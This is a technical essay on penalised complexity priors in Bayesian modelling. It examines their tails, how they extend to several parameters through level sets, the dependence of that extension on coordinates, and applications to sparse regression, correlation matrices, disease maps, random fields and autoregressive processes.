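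Simpson and colleagues found in their experiments that Gaussian tails, which are lighter than exponential ones, did badly when the true model was moderately flexible. In their reply to Dunson, they say that a half-normal prior on the distance had pulled their estimates too far towards the base model, while the exponential had caused no obvious harm. They cite Klein and Kneib (2016), *Scale-Dependent Priors for Variance Parameters in Structured Additive Distributional Regression*, as experimental confirmation. Klein and Kneib used models in which several features of the outcome's distribution, not only its mean, depend on smooth curves and other effects. They compared a "scale-dependent" prior with inverse-gamma, half-normal, half-Cauchy and uniform priors in simulations and two applications. The scale-dependent prior is the PC prior under another name, an exponential distribution on σ, as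 the formula in *Flexible Bayesian Modeling of Counts* shows.

Of those five priors, only the inverse-gamma has zero density at the base model. The half-normal's density is highest at zero and decreases from there, so it passes the check, and its problem must be in the tail. Setting Prob(σ > 1) = 0.01 for three of the priors shows how much their tails differ.

| Prior on σ | Median of σ | Prob(σ < 0.01) | Prob(σ > 2) |
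|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0.26 | 2% | 1 in 4 million |
| Exponential (PC) | 0.15 | 4.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half-Cauchy | 0.016 | 36% | 1 in 200 |

If the user has set the limit too low and the true σ is 2, the half-normal pulls the estimate of σ down far more than the exponential does. The half-Cauchy hardly pulls it down at all, but to satisfy the same scale statement it must put a third of its probability below 0.01. Which tail is best therefore depends on what one holds equal. The exponential is a reasonable compromise for a single σ, though not for regressions in which few of many variables matter.

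### A test by other researchers

Most of the evidence so far comes from the people who proposed the method. Holtz, Ehlers and colleagues (2025), who are outside that group, provide a comparison in *Dynamic Skewness in Stochastic Volatility Models*. They model daily financial returns whose volatility and skewness both change over time. The changing skewness means that large losses may be more common than large gains in one year and less common in another. The skewness follows a random walk, and the standard deviation of its daily steps, $\sigma_\alpha$, is the flexibility parameter. When $\sigma_\alpha$ is zero, the skewness is constant.

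They simulated 300 series of 1,500 days for each setting and tried three priors from the literature. The first was an inverse-gamma prior that peaks near $\sigma_\alpha$ = 0.10. The second was an exponential prior whose unknown mean has a prior heavily concentrated near zero. The third was the PC prior with a median of 0.5, several times larger than any value they simulated. The table gives the average estimate under the less persistent of their two volatility settings, with the coverage of the 95% interval in brackets.

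| True $\sigma_\alpha$ | Inverse-gamma | Exponential with unknown mean | PC prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.074 (0%) | 0.003 (31%) | 0.021 (98%) |
| 0.05 | 0.083 (39%) | 0.041 (60%) | 0.059 (90%) |
| 0.10 | 0.103 (100%) | 0.105 (85%) | 0.121 (91%) |

The top row shows the clearest case of an overfitting prior in any of these studies. When the skewness hardly changed, the inverse-gamma prior produced estimates seven times too large, and none of its 300 intervals contained the true value. Coverage was also zero under the other volatility setting. The data here were informative enough for the prior's lack of mass near the base model to matter.

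The second prior's density rises without limit towards the base model, so it satisfies the definition of a prior that avoids overfitting. It still failed in about two thirds of the data sets at $\sigma_\alpha$ = 0.01 because it pulled the estimates too close to zero. In the more persistent setting it also failed at $\sigma_\alpha$ = 0.10, with an average estimate of 0.043 and a coverage of 44%. Checking only the height of the density at zero would not have revealed these failures.

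Holtz and colleagues describe the PC prior's bias as minimal at a true value of 0.01, but its average estimate there is about twice that. Its coverage is good because the intervals are wide, running on average from 0.001 to 0.050. Where the true value lay near the peak of the inverse-gamma prior, that prior's typical error was about a third as large as the PC prior's. This is to be expected, since a prior concentrated around a particular value does best when that value is right, while the PC prior does tolerably well throughout.

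For Bitcoin returns from 2017 to 2022, they estimate $\sigma_\alpha$ at 0.02, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.04, and see evidence of changing skewness. The simulated series with a true value of 0.01 gave almost the same estimate and interval. They ran no simulations at exactly zero, so we can't tell how often a series with constant skewness would also give similar results.

The 2026 spline study can't add to this comparison because it compares two models that both have PC priors. Simpson and colleagues' disease maps are closer to the large models they had in mind, but nobody knows the true effects there. They say that none of the models in their theoretical work is realistically complicated, and that hardly any theory exists for models that are.

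Larger models also complicate the check. Suppose a model has two random effects with the same number of groups, and each σ has the PC prior from the gamma comparison. Each prior passes the check on its own and gives a 4.6% probability that its σ is below 0.01. The distance from the model with neither effect is $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, and the probability that this distance is below 0.01 is 0.17%. The density of the distance is zero at zero, so the two priors together overfit by the same definition under which each passes alone.

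## Why the distance alone fixes no prior on several parameters

Two priors that each pass alone can fail jointly because the distance alone doesn't determine a joint prior. An exponential distribution on the distance fully specifies the prior for a single parameter that can move away from its base in only one direction, but not for two or more parameters.

Robert and Rousseau correctly point out in their comment that unless ξ is one-dimensional, the approach "fails to define a prior on ξ per se", and the analyst has to make further choices. They also rightly object that the Jacobian in the change-of-variables formula is undefined when ξ has more than one dimension. The formula multiplies the exponential density by $|d'(\xi)|$, but with two parameters the distance has two partial derivatives, which don't form a square matrix and so have no determinant to use as that factor.

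### One parameter with two directions

The gap already appears with a single correlation. In an autoregressive process with base ρ = 0, positive and negative correlations mirror each other, so Sørbye and Rue's equal split seems natural. Often there is no such symmetry. Simpson and colleagues analyse whether 537 children in Ohio wheezed at the ages of seven, eight, nine and ten, and in one version of their model every pair of ages has the same correlation ρ. Four quantities cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, so ρ has to be above −1/3. The distance from independence is

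$$d(\rho) = \sqrt{-\ln\big[(1+3\rho)(1-\rho)^3\big]}$$

A correlation of 0.5 lies at a distance of 1.08, and so does a correlation of −0.284.

The PC prior's density falls faster, per unit of ρ, on the negative side, where the model changes faster. In this respect the prior accounts for the asymmetry automatically, as Simpson and colleagues write, but the distance does not determine how much probability each side should have. With a penalty rate of 1, an equal split gives ρ a 17% probability of exceeding 0.5. If the analyst puts all the probability on the positive side, because a child who wheezes at seven is surely more likely to wheeze at eight, the figure is 34%. The distance has the same exponential distribution in both cases.

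Bolin and colleagues allow a separate penalty rate for each of two directions. When neither direction has a maximum distance, each gets half the probability. This rule is clear, but it is a convention, and it gives both directions equal probability even if the user has penalised one ten times as heavily as the other.

### Level sets

With more parameters, the analyst has to divide the probability among infinitely many models instead of two. Suppose that eight examiners share the marking of the school test, and that some are stricter than others. The model now has two random effects, one for schools with standard deviation σ₁ and one for examiners with standard deviation σ₂. Kullback-Leibler divergences add up for independent effects. Each effect contributes an amount proportional to its variance, and both have eight groups, so after the usual rescaling the distance from a model with neither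 effect is

$$d(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

The models at a distance of $d = 20$ points form a quarter circle, which is the level set for that distance. At one end the standard deviation between schools is 20 points and the standard deviation between examiners is zero, at the other end these values are swapped, and in the middle both are about 14. With three parameters a level set is a surface, and with $n$ parameters it has $n-1$ dimensions.

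Any prior on the two parameters splits into two factors:

$$\pi(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) \;\longleftrightarrow\; \pi(d)\;\times\;\pi(\text{position on the level set}\mid d)$$

The constant-rate principle fixes the first factor but not the second. An analyst could satisfy all four principles and still put all the probability at one end of every quarter circle, which would rule out differences between examiners.

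### The uniform completion

Simpson and colleagues fill the gap by making the prior uniform on each level set, an option that Robert and Rousseau also mention. The models at the same distance are equally complex by the chosen measure, so it seems fair to treat them alike. To write down the density, they pair the distance with a second function, φ, which gives the position on the level set. With J for the matrix of derivatives of $(d, \varphi)$, and $|S_d|$ for the size of the level set (its length, area or volume), their general formula is

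$$\pi(\xi) = \frac{\lambda}{|S_{d(\xi)}|}\; e^{-\lambda d(\xi)}\;|\det \mathbf{J}(\xi)|$$

Adding φ makes the matrix square, which gives Robert and Rousseau's missing determinant a definition. The formula is correct only if φ itself measures length or area along the level set, and Bolin and colleagues include a correction factor for other choices. An equivalent form needs no φ:

$$\pi(\xi) = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda d(\xi)}\;\frac{\|\nabla d(\xi)\|}{|S_{d(\xi)}|}$$

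The gradient $\nabla d$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $d$, and its length shows how tightly the level sets are packed around $\xi$. With a single parameter, the gradient is $d'(\xi)$ and the size of a level set is the number of points in it. The formula then reduces to the original one when the level set has one point, and to the equal split when it has two.

The construction needs two assumptions. The first is that the gradient never vanishes away from the base, so that the level sets are smooth and don't run into one another. Robert and Rousseau think this "sounds rather unrealistic" in general, although it holds for the schools and examiners. The second is that every level set is compact, meaning closed and bounded. A uniform distribution cannot exist on a curve of infinite length, just as no distribution can give every whole number the same probability.

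### Uniform in which coordinates?

Length and area depend on how the analyst writes the parameters. Neither Simpson and colleagues nor Bolin and colleagues work through the case of two random effects, but the results follow directly from their definitions. Let $w$ be the schools' share of the total variance:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose first that the analyst works with standard deviations. A point on the quarter circle of radius $d$ has $\sigma_1 = d\sin\theta$ and $\sigma_2 = d\cos\theta$, and a uniform distribution on the arc makes the angle θ uniform between 0 and π/2. The share is then $w = \sin^2\theta$, which gives

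$$\text{Prob}(w<0.1) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.20$$

A colleague works with the variances $v_1 = \sigma_1^2$ and $v_2 = \sigma_2^2$ instead. The same level set is now the straight segment $v_1+v_2 = d^2$. A uniform distribution on this segment makes $w$ uniform between 0 and 1, so Prob($w$ < 0.1) = 0.10. The two analysts agree on the base model, the distance, the penalty rate and the use of a uniform distribution on the level set, but their probabilities that schools account for less than a tenth of the variation differ by a factor of two.

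A third analyst who works with precisions gets no prior, because the level set is then the curve $1/\tau_1 + 1/\tau_2 = d^2$, which extends to infinity at both ends as one effect vanishes and its precision grows without limit. Bolin and colleagues found the same problem for a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean $m$ and standard deviation σ, where the base model puts all the probability on zero. The level sets are semicircles in the coordinates $m$ and σ, but they are unbounded when the precision replaces σ.

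The published formulas contain the same ambiguity. Simpson and colleagues give exact densities for two special cases, one where the distance depends on a weighted sum of non-negative parameters and one where it depends on a quadratic form, such as a sum of squares. A model with two random effects fits both cases. Its distance depends on a sum when the parameters are variances and on a sum of squares when they are standard deviations (restricted to positive values), so the two formulas give it different priors.

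With several parameters, PC priors therefore lose invariance to reparameterisation, one of their main advantages, although Simpson and colleagues write that the multivariate extension "has all the features of the univariate case". A level set for one parameter consists of separate points, whose number is the same in any coordinates, but for several parameters it can be a curve, whose length depends on the coordinates. Bolin and colleagues accept this and ask the analyst to choose a reference parameterisation, apply the uniform rule there, and transform the resulting prior to any other coordinates. The prior is then consistent, but the analyst has made another choice that can't be seen from the base model or the scale statement.

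### Where the choice of coordinates matters

This can easily go wrong with regression coefficients. Suppose two measured variables are uncorrelated and have the same spread, and the base model sets both coefficients to zero. With suitable scaling, the distance is $\sqrt{\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2}$ and its level sets are circles. If someone then records the second variable in centimetres instead of millimetres, its values shrink to a tenth, its coefficient has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the level sets become ellipses.

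Bolin and colleagues make the prior uniform over the surface of such ellipses. The probability that the first variable contributes less than a tenth of the squared distance then drops from 20% to 6%, although only the units of the second variable have changed. For quadratic distances, Simpson and colleagues keep the probability at 20% by drawing a point uniformly on a circle and then stretching the circle into the ellipse. Both papers describe their priors as uniform on the level sets.

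Bolin and colleagues' prior for extreme events is a more surprising case. The generalised Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a tail index ξ, and higher values of ξ mean heavier tails. For ξ alone, they put the base at ξ = 0, the lightest tail they allow, and in their example ξ has a 1% probability of exceeding 0.5. For σ and ξ together, the base is σ = 0, where every event has size zero, and the distance is σ/(1 − ξ), which is the mean size of an event. The level sets are straight lines, and the joint density is

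$$\pi(\sigma,\xi) = \frac{\eta}{1-\xi}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta\,\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big)$$

where η is the penalty rate. Bolin and colleagues admit that this prior may look counter-intuitive, because it concentrates near σ = 0 and ξ = 1, where the tail is heaviest. They explain that the level curves crowd together there. Integrating over σ gives an even starker result: ξ is uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that ξ exceeds 0.5 is therefore 50% for every penalty rate. The joint prior penalises large events but puts no penalty on heavy tails as such, so a user who expected it to extend the prior for ξ alone would be badly misled.

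A natural remedy is to measure length along the level set in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates. One option is the Fisher information, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move. For the hidden school and examiner effects, however, a small step in σ₁ has a length proportional to the step divided by σ₁. Length then grows without limit as either effect vanishes, so every quarter circle is infinitely long and has no uniform distribution. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 avoids this problem. Between two Gaussian effects with mean zero, it is proportional to the difference in their standard deviations, so by this measure the analyst who uses standard deviations is right and the one who uses variances is wrong. It would also make the regression prior independent of units. Bolin and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a model is from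 the base, but they measure lengths along the level sets with ordinary Euclidean length in the chosen parameters.

### The usual practice of independent priors

Most users of PC priors never meet the uniform completion. They give σ₁ and σ₂ independent exponential priors, which settles the second factor without anyone having to think about it. If both have the rate λ, the schools' share is below a tenth when σ₁ is less than a third of σ₂. For independent exponentials this has a probability of

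$$\text{Prob}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}<\frac13\right) = \frac{1/3}{1+1/3} = 0.25$$

The joint density is proportional to $e^{-\lambda(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$, so it falls at a constant rate in the sum of the standard deviations, not in the distance. Of two models equally far from the base, the one with a single large effect has a higher density than the one with two moderate effects, and the ratio of the two densities grows with the distance.

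The distance itself no longer has an exponential distribution. Its density is

$$\pi(d) = \lambda^2 d\int_0^{\pi/2} e^{-\lambda d(\sin\theta+\cos\theta)}\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{\pi}{2}\,\lambda^2 d \quad\text{for small } d$$

This is zero at $d = 0$, so the joint prior overfits by Simpson and colleagues' criterion. The table compares the three priors, again by direct calculation. The last column uses a rate of 0.046 per point, so that σ exceeds 100 points with probability 0.01. It also assumes that the examiners' standard deviation is known to be 20 points.

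| Prior | Prob($w$ < 0.1) | Density of $d$ at the base | Prob(σ₁ < 1 point), given σ₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on arcs in standard deviations | 20% | λ | 4.2% |
| Uniform on segments in variances | 10% | λ | 0.3% |
| Independent exponentials | 25% | 0 | 4.5% |

The prior in the middle row fully obeys Occam's razor for the joint distance. But once it is clear that examiners differ, it makes identical schools very improbable. For a known σ₂, its density is zero at σ₁ = 0, the fault for which Simpson and colleagues reject gamma priors on a precision. Independent exponentials have the opposite problem, since they handle each effect well but give too little weight to the model with neither effect. Only the prior that is uniform in standard deviations passes both checks. This is a good practical reason to choose those coordinates for random effects, though the choice doesn't follow from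 the four principles.

The prior probability near the base model falls quickly as the number of effects grows. With $p$ independent effects, the density of the joint distance $d$ near zero is proportional to $d^{\,p-1}$. Under the PC prior from the gamma comparison, a single effect has a 38% probability of lying within 0.1 of its base. The probability that the joint distance is below 0.1 is 12% for two effects and about one in two million for ten.

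The criterion is very strict when applied jointly. If the joint density of two standard deviations is bounded, the density of the distance must be zero at the base, because the length of a quarter circle shrinks to zero with its radius. A prior can therefore meet the criterion only if its joint density becomes infinite at the base, as it does for the prior that is uniform on arcs. The independent prior is also much milder than a gamma prior, because its joint density is still highest where both effects vanish. The data can therefore pull the posterior there without having to overcome a prior density of zero.

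Simpson and colleagues could reply that they never meant the check to be applied to priors jointly. They explain in the published version that it is easy to carry out because they set priors one component at a time. But in the preprint they also conclude that in hierarchical models "it is not enough to simply focus on the marginal properties" of the priors. By that standard the joint calculation is a fair test, and independent PC priors do poorly on it when a model has many components.

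### Many coefficients, few real effects

Sparse regression is the one setting where Simpson and colleagues themselves report that their priors fail. An analyst has measured $p$ variables, perhaps thousands, and believes that only a few affect the outcome. Each coefficient gets its own standard deviation, and each standard deviation gets the same exponential prior:

$$\beta_j \sim N(0,\sigma_j^2), \qquad \sigma_j \sim \text{Exponential}(\lambda), \qquad j = 1,\dots,p$$

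A continuous prior never makes a coefficient exactly zero, so Simpson and colleagues count a coefficient as present if its absolute value exceeds $1/p$. If we knew that $s_0$ coefficients were truly non-zero, a sensible λ would make the expected number with absolute value above $1/p$ equal to $s_0$. They prove that this λ must grow like $p/\log p$. The corresponding limit $U$ shrinks towards zero like $(\log p)/p$, which is too tight for the prior to allow any sizeable effects. They conclude that the prior cannot favour models that are sparse and still have moderately large coefficients.

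The conclusion is right, but the rate in the theorem appears to be too low. For 1,000 coefficients, ten of them real, $p/\log p$ is about 145. At that rate a typical σ is several times larger than the threshold of 1/1,000, and about 710 coefficients are expected to exceed it. Solving the condition numerically gives a λ of about 5,600. In general, λ has to grow faster than $p$, or the proportion of coefficients above $1/p$ would not shrink. Simpson and colleagues describe the same rate as a minimum when they extend the theorem to half-Cauchy priors, and it makes sense to read it that way here too. The correction strengthens their case, because with λ = 5,600 the probability that a given coefficient exceeds 0.1 is only about $10^{-44}$.

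One of their two explanations for the failure is that they chose the wrong base model. They wanted a prior for the case where few coefficients are non-zero, but a product of independent PC priors uses a base model in which every coefficient is zero. They write that a better application of their principles would measure complexity by the number of non-zero coefficients, give that number an exponentially decreasing prior, and then put PC priors on the selected coefficients. Existing theory supports such priors, but this is a spike-and-slab prior, which requires the difficult search over combinations of coefficients that they had hoped to avoid.

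Their other explanation is the exponential tail, so in practice they replace the exponential distribution on each σ with a half-Cauchy. This gives the horseshoe prior of Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2009), which pulls each estimate towards zero by some fraction. In the standard version, the density of that fraction peaks at zero and one, forming the horseshoe shape that gives the prior its name, so most coefficients are either left almost unchanged or removed almost entirely. *Handling Sparsity via the Horseshoe* lists robustness to unknown sparsity and to large signals among the prior's main advantages. If the scale of the half-Cauchy is set so that ten of 1,000 coefficients are again expected above 1/1,000, a given coefficient exceeds 0.1 with a probability of about one in 10,000, instead of $10^{-44}$.

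Simpson and colleagues can justify this departure from the constant rate by their own principles, because the distance here is a standard deviation, which statisticians understand well. They say this is the only case they have met in which the exponential tail causes trouble. They leave open whether high-dimensional problems need heavy tails or whether such tails are "just more forgiving of our poor prior specification".

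Sparsity concerns how the total variance is divided among the coefficients, which is determined by the position on the level set. The rate λ does not affect sparsity, because raising λ shrinks all the σ's in proportion and leaves their shares of the variance unchanged. The next table gives the share of the total prior variance held by the ten largest of 1,000 effects, calculated from the definition of each prior.

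| Prior on 1,000 standard deviations | Share of the ten largest |
|---|---|
| One common σ for all | 1% |
| Uniform on level sets, in variances | 6% |
| Uniform on level sets, in standard deviations | 8% |
| Independent exponentials | 16% |
| Independent half-Cauchys | typically over 90% |

In a sparse model with ten real effects, the share would be close to 100%. No penalty rate can bring the exponential priors near that figure. Both uniform completions do even worse, although they follow the exponential law for the joint distance exactly, because a random point on a high-dimensional level set almost always has many effects of similar size. Spreading probability evenly among equally distant models is therefore a bad choice when the analyst believes that most of those models are wrong. To favour sparse models, a prior has to favour the parts of the level set where a few effects dominate the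 total, as the half-Cauchy does through its heavy tail.

The Bayesian lasso fails in a similar way. It gives each coefficient a Laplace density, which falls exponentially on both sides of zero. The rate must be high to remove the irrelevant coefficients but low to leave the real ones alone. Simpson filed a blog post about it, *The king must die (repost)* (2021), under "Things that don't work". Bolin and colleagues show that it belongs to the same family as PC priors, because penalising the Wasserstein distance one coefficient at a time gives each coefficient a Laplace density. This density is also equivalent to an exponential prior on each variance, so the ten largest effects have the same 6% share as in the second row of the table.

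Bolin and colleagues compared the lasso with two of their own priors on simulated data with 400 coefficients, either 100 or 200 of them equal to 1 and the rest zero. Half of the non-zero coefficients belonged to variables measured on a tenth of the usual scale. The lasso's estimates of those coefficients were strongly biased, and their own priors had better coverage. They attribute the difference to the lasso not accounting for the variables' scales, so the comparison supports standardising variables but doesn't show that either prior can find sparse models. They say the coefficient-by-coefficient version isn't suitable for that.

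Robert and Rousseau think that Simpson and colleagues went wrong by requiring each variance to be small independently. They would introduce one global scale instead:

$$\boldsymbol\beta \sim N(0,\; \tau^{-1}\mathbf{D}), \qquad \mathbf{D} = \text{diag}(D_{11},\dots,D_{pp})$$

The PC prior then applies only to τ, so the distance in that part of the model depends on a single parameter again. They consider this closer in spirit to the horseshoe. The approach is sensible, but it leaves open the prior on $\mathbf{D}$, which they don't specify. If all the entries of $\mathbf{D}$ are equal, every coefficient shares one standard deviation, which is the least sparse prior in the table. If the square roots of the entries have half-Cauchy priors, the model can have a few large effects among many tiny ones, and the PC prior can control their overall size. The choice of half-Cauchy priors would then come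 from what statisticians know about sparse problems, since the distance from the base model gives no reason to prefer them.

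## Ways to complete the prior for several parameters

Rue (2017), in *you might like to give a talk about how priors are useful*, describes a student who asked how to set priors for five hyperparameters at once, and admits to not believing the advice that followed. A distribution on the distance solves only part of that problem, because it leaves open how to divide the probability among models equally far from the base. Analysts can do this in four ways, each of which needs an assumption that the four principles don't contain.

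### Spreading the probability evenly: correlation matrices

The Six Cities study of air pollution recorded whether children in Ohio wheezed at ages seven, eight, nine and ten. Simpson and colleagues give each child four hidden Gaussian scores, one for each age, and the child wheezes at an age when that score is above zero. The scores' correlation matrix **R** has six separate correlations. Earlier priors for such matrices had problems. A prior that is flat over all valid matrices concentrates each correlation around zero, and with many variables the Jeffreys prior pushes most of them towards 1 or −1.

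The base model is independence. Every correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal, which simplifies the KLD between the two Gaussian distributions and leaves

$$d(\mathbf R) = \sqrt{-\ln\det\mathbf R}$$

The determinant is 1 when the scores are uncorrelated and falls to 0 as one score becomes an exact combination of the others.

A uniform distribution on the level sets needs coordinates. Simpson and colleagues write **R** as a product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, with entries made of sines and cosines of angles $\theta_{ij}$ between 0 and π. For three variables this gives

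$$r_{12}=\cos\theta_{21},\quad r_{13}=\cos\theta_{31},\quad r_{23}=\cos\theta_{21}\cos\theta_{31}+\sin\theta_{21}\sin\theta_{31}\cos\theta_{32}$$

The last cosine, $\cos\theta_{32}$, is the partial correlation between the second and third variables, meaning the correlation that remains after allowing for the first. The determinant is the product of the squared sines, so the squared distance is a plain sum:

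$$d^2=\sum_{i>j} g_{ij},\qquad g_{ij}=-2\ln\sin\theta_{ij}$$

Drawing a matrix from the prior then takes four steps:

1. Draw a distance $d$ from an exponential distribution with rate λ.
2. Divide $d^2$ at random into one part $g$ for each pair of variables, with all divisions equally likely.
3. Turn each part into a cosine, $\pm\sqrt{1-e^{-g}}$, and choose its sign by a coin flip.
4. Assemble the correlations from the cosines.

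The result depends on which variable comes first. For three variables at a distance of 1, the typical (root mean square) size of $r_{12}$ is 0.51 and that of $r_{23}$ is 0.47. At a distance of 2, these rise to 0.79 and 0.67. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and average over all orders for their figures, without recommending this in practice. They report that the distributions for different pairs were very similar even without averaging. This description seems fair close to independence, but less so at a distance of 2.

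The choice of coordinates matters more. For a small partial correlation ψ, $g$ is about ψ², so spreading the prior evenly over $g$ makes the density of ψ fall to zero at ψ = 0 whenever the other parameters are away from their base. Once some ages are clearly correlated, the prior rules out exact conditional independence for any other pair. The prior uniform in variances has the same problem for schools and examiners.

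To choose λ, Simpson and colleagues sampled matrices and estimated how often a correlation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value. This happened about 80% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 20% with λ = 1.0. They fitted the wheezing data with both values, and the estimated effect of the mother's smoking hardly changed. They also fitted the simpler model, in which all pairs of ages share one correlation, with the same two values of λ. The posterior for the smoking effect became about 10% less variable. Since the two models' priors penalise the same distance at the same rate, Simpson and colleagues attribute the reduction to the simpler model rather than the prior.

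But two priors can put the same distribution on distance and still imply different distributions for the correlations. If positive and negative values are equally likely, the one-correlation model with λ = 0.1 gives the correlation a 45% chance of exceeding 0.5 in absolute value, compared with 80% in the general model. The paper's explanation is probably still right, because a tenfold change in λ made little difference to the smoking effect.

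### Choosing parameters with separate meanings: disease maps

A map of disease rates often contains an effect $v$ that varies independently from region to region and a smooth effect $u$ that makes each region resemble its neighbours. The classic model by Besag, York and Mollié gives each effect its own precision, and analysts usually gave the two precisions independent gamma priors. Simpson and colleagues object that the size of the smooth effect at a given precision depends on the shape of the map, so a prior that suits one country may not suit another. They add that the two effects overlap, because the smooth one can absorb some of the independent variation. They conclude that the priors on the two precisions should depend heavily on each other.

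Instead of designing a dependent prior, they change the parameters. After standardising the smooth effect (written $u^*$), they model the logarithm of the relative risk in region $i$ as

$$\eta_i=\mu+\text{covariates}+\frac{1}{\sqrt\tau}\left(\sqrt{1-\varphi}\;v_i+\sqrt{\varphi}\;u_i^*\right)$$

This is the BYM2 model, in which τ controls the total regional variation and φ is the smooth share. A region's total variance stays at about 1/τ whatever the value of φ. Each parameter then gets its own PC prior. For τ this is the usual exponential prior on $1/\sqrt\tau$. For φ, with its base at zero, the distance is

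$$d(\varphi)^2=\sum_i\Big[\varphi(e_i-1)-\ln\big(1+\varphi(e_i-1)\big)\Big]$$

where the $e_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of $u^*$, which the computer works out once for each map. The precision τ does not appear in this formula because it scales the flexible model and the base model alike.

The distance from a map with no regional variation is approximately $1/\sqrt\tau$, and φ gives the position on the level set. This method therefore replaces the uniform distribution on that set with a second PC prior that has its own base model. The joint distance keeps its exponential distribution, which it loses when the two standard deviations have independent priors. The method also assumes that the analyst's opinion about the smooth share does not depend on the total, which is easier to accept than independence between two precisions whose effects overlap.

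The German larynx data show that an estimate of φ can move far from its base despite such a prior. The 544 districts recorded 7,283 deaths, an average of 13.4 each. The prior gave φ a two-thirds probability of being below one half, yet the posterior concentrated near 1, so practically all the regional variation left after accounting for the lung cancer covariate was smooth. The posterior for τ was also narrower than in Simpson and colleagues' earlier examples, which they attribute to the fairly high counts. The true φ for these districts is unknown, so the result does not show whether the estimate is accurate.

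### Ordering the departures: random fields and time series

Some parameters are too closely linked for a simple reparameterisation to separate them. A Gaussian random field is a random surface, such as rainfall over a region, whose values at any set of places are jointly Gaussian. The widely used Matérn family has two parameters once its smoothness is fixed. The standard deviation σ is the typical size of the surface's deviations from its mean, and the range ϱ is roughly the distance at which the correlation falls to 0.1.

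Fuglstad, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing Priors that Penalize the Complexity of Gaussian Random Fields*, start from the fact that data from a limited area cannot determine σ and ϱ separately. With an exponential covariance, for example, doubling both σ² and ϱ changes the overall level of the surface but hardly affects its pattern within the area. Even unlimited measurements inside the area would determine only the ratio σ²/ϱ. The prior therefore affects the estimates of σ and ϱ however dense the data are. Fuglstad and colleagues doubted that a uniform distribution on level sets would help, because they could not say in which coordinates it should be uniform.

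They build the prior in stages. For the exponential covariance, let $c=\sigma/\sqrt\varrho$, the combination that dense data can determine.

1. Hold $c$ fixed and vary the range, with infinite range as the base. In $D$ dimensions the distance is proportional to $\varrho^{-D/2}$, which gets an exponential prior. On a flat map, this means that 1/ϱ has an exponential distribution.
2. Hold the range fixed and vary $c$, with $c=0$ as the base. Since $c$ only scales the surface, it gets an exponential prior.
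3. Choose the rate in step 2 separately for each range, so that σ exceeds a limit σ₀ with the same probability α₂ at every range.

In terms of σ and ϱ, the joint prior is then

$$\pi(\sigma,\varrho)=\frac D2\,\lambda_1\lambda_2\,\varrho^{-D/2-1}\,e^{-\lambda_1\varrho^{-D/2}}\,e^{-\lambda_2\sigma}$$

where $\lambda_1=-\ln(\alpha_1)\,\varrho_0^{D/2}$ gives ranges below ϱ₀ a probability of α₁, and $\lambda_2=-\ln(\alpha_2)/\sigma_0$.

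The density is the product of a factor for σ and a factor for ϱ, so the two are independent. This independence comes from step 3, not from the distance. If the rate for $c$ were the same at every range, a 5% probability that σ exceeds σ₀ would become 22% at four times the range. Fuglstad and colleagues in effect assume that the user's opinion about the size of the surface doesn't depend on the range.

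The choice of what to hold fixed is less arbitrary, because if σ stays fixed while the range changes, $c$ changes too, and the KLD between the two complete surfaces is infinite. This argument holds in up to three dimensions, which covers ordinary maps.

One test of the PC prior used surfaces measured at 25 random places in a unit square, with a true σ of 1. When the true range was also 1, the Jeffreys prior gave 95% intervals with good coverage, but their average length was 295 for the variance and 376 for the range. With well-chosen limits, the PC prior's intervals for the variance had an average length of about 3.1, also with good coverage. Coverage was good when σ₀ was between 2.5 and 40 times the true σ and ϱ₀ was between a tenth and two fifths of the true range. It was too low when σ₀ was below the true σ or ϱ₀ was above the true range. Users don't know the true values, so they should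 set generous limits, which can be off by a fair margin without much harm. On coverage alone, a uniform prior on the logarithm of the range did best.

Autoregressive processes have a natural order, because a process that depends on $k$ earlier values extends one that depends on $k-1$. Sørbye and Rue describe each extension by a partial autocorrelation $\psi_k$, the correlation between values $k$ steps apart after allowing for the values between them. Any combination of numbers between −1 and 1 gives a valid stationary process, whereas the usual regression coefficients have to satisfy complicated constraints. For a series of $n$ values, the distance from the process of order $k-1$ is

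$$d(\psi_k)=\sqrt{-(n-k)\ln(1-\psi_k^2)}$$

Each step's distance doesn't depend on the earlier partial autocorrelations, so every $\psi_k$ gets a prior of the same shape with its own rate. The squared distances add up to the squared distance from independence, as the $g_{ij}$ do for a correlation matrix. But Sørbye and Rue give each step's distance its own exponential distribution instead of dividing a single total evenly. The density of $\psi_k$ therefore stays positive at zero whatever the other values are, which corrects the fault in the correlation-matrix prior. However, the joint distance from independence no longer has an exponential distribution, and its density at the base model is zero.

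The user sets all the rates by choosing the share of the variance that the first lag is expected to leave unexplained and the factor by which the expected contribution shrinks from one lag to the next. If both are 0.5, the expected values of $\psi_1^2$, $\psi_2^2$ and $\psi_3^2$ are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the rates are 0.87, 1.94 and 3.33.

Sørbye and Rue compared this prior with the reference prior by fitting a third-order process to series of 50 values, with 1,000 series for each of six true processes. Estimates of $\psi_3$ were more accurate under the PC prior for all six processes. In white noise, the typical error was 0.111, compared with 0.135 under the reference prior. The test favoured the PC prior, since the true $\psi_3$ was zero in five cases and −0.1 in the sixth. When the second partial autocorrelation was larger than the first (0.3 after 0.2), the PC prior's 95% intervals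 for $\psi_2$ contained the true value only 88% of the time, compared with 92% for the reference prior. They advise using equal shrinkage at all lags if there is reason to doubt that later lags matter less. One-step forecasts were very similar under both priors.

Robert and Rousseau compare PC priors to Russian dolls, where each shell adds a level of complexity and the modeller has to decide the order of the shells. They doubt that this is realistic in a hierarchical model whose parameters have only local meaning. Their criticism is awkward for Simpson and colleagues, who make the same objection to reference priors, saying that the need for an order can lead to farcical situations.

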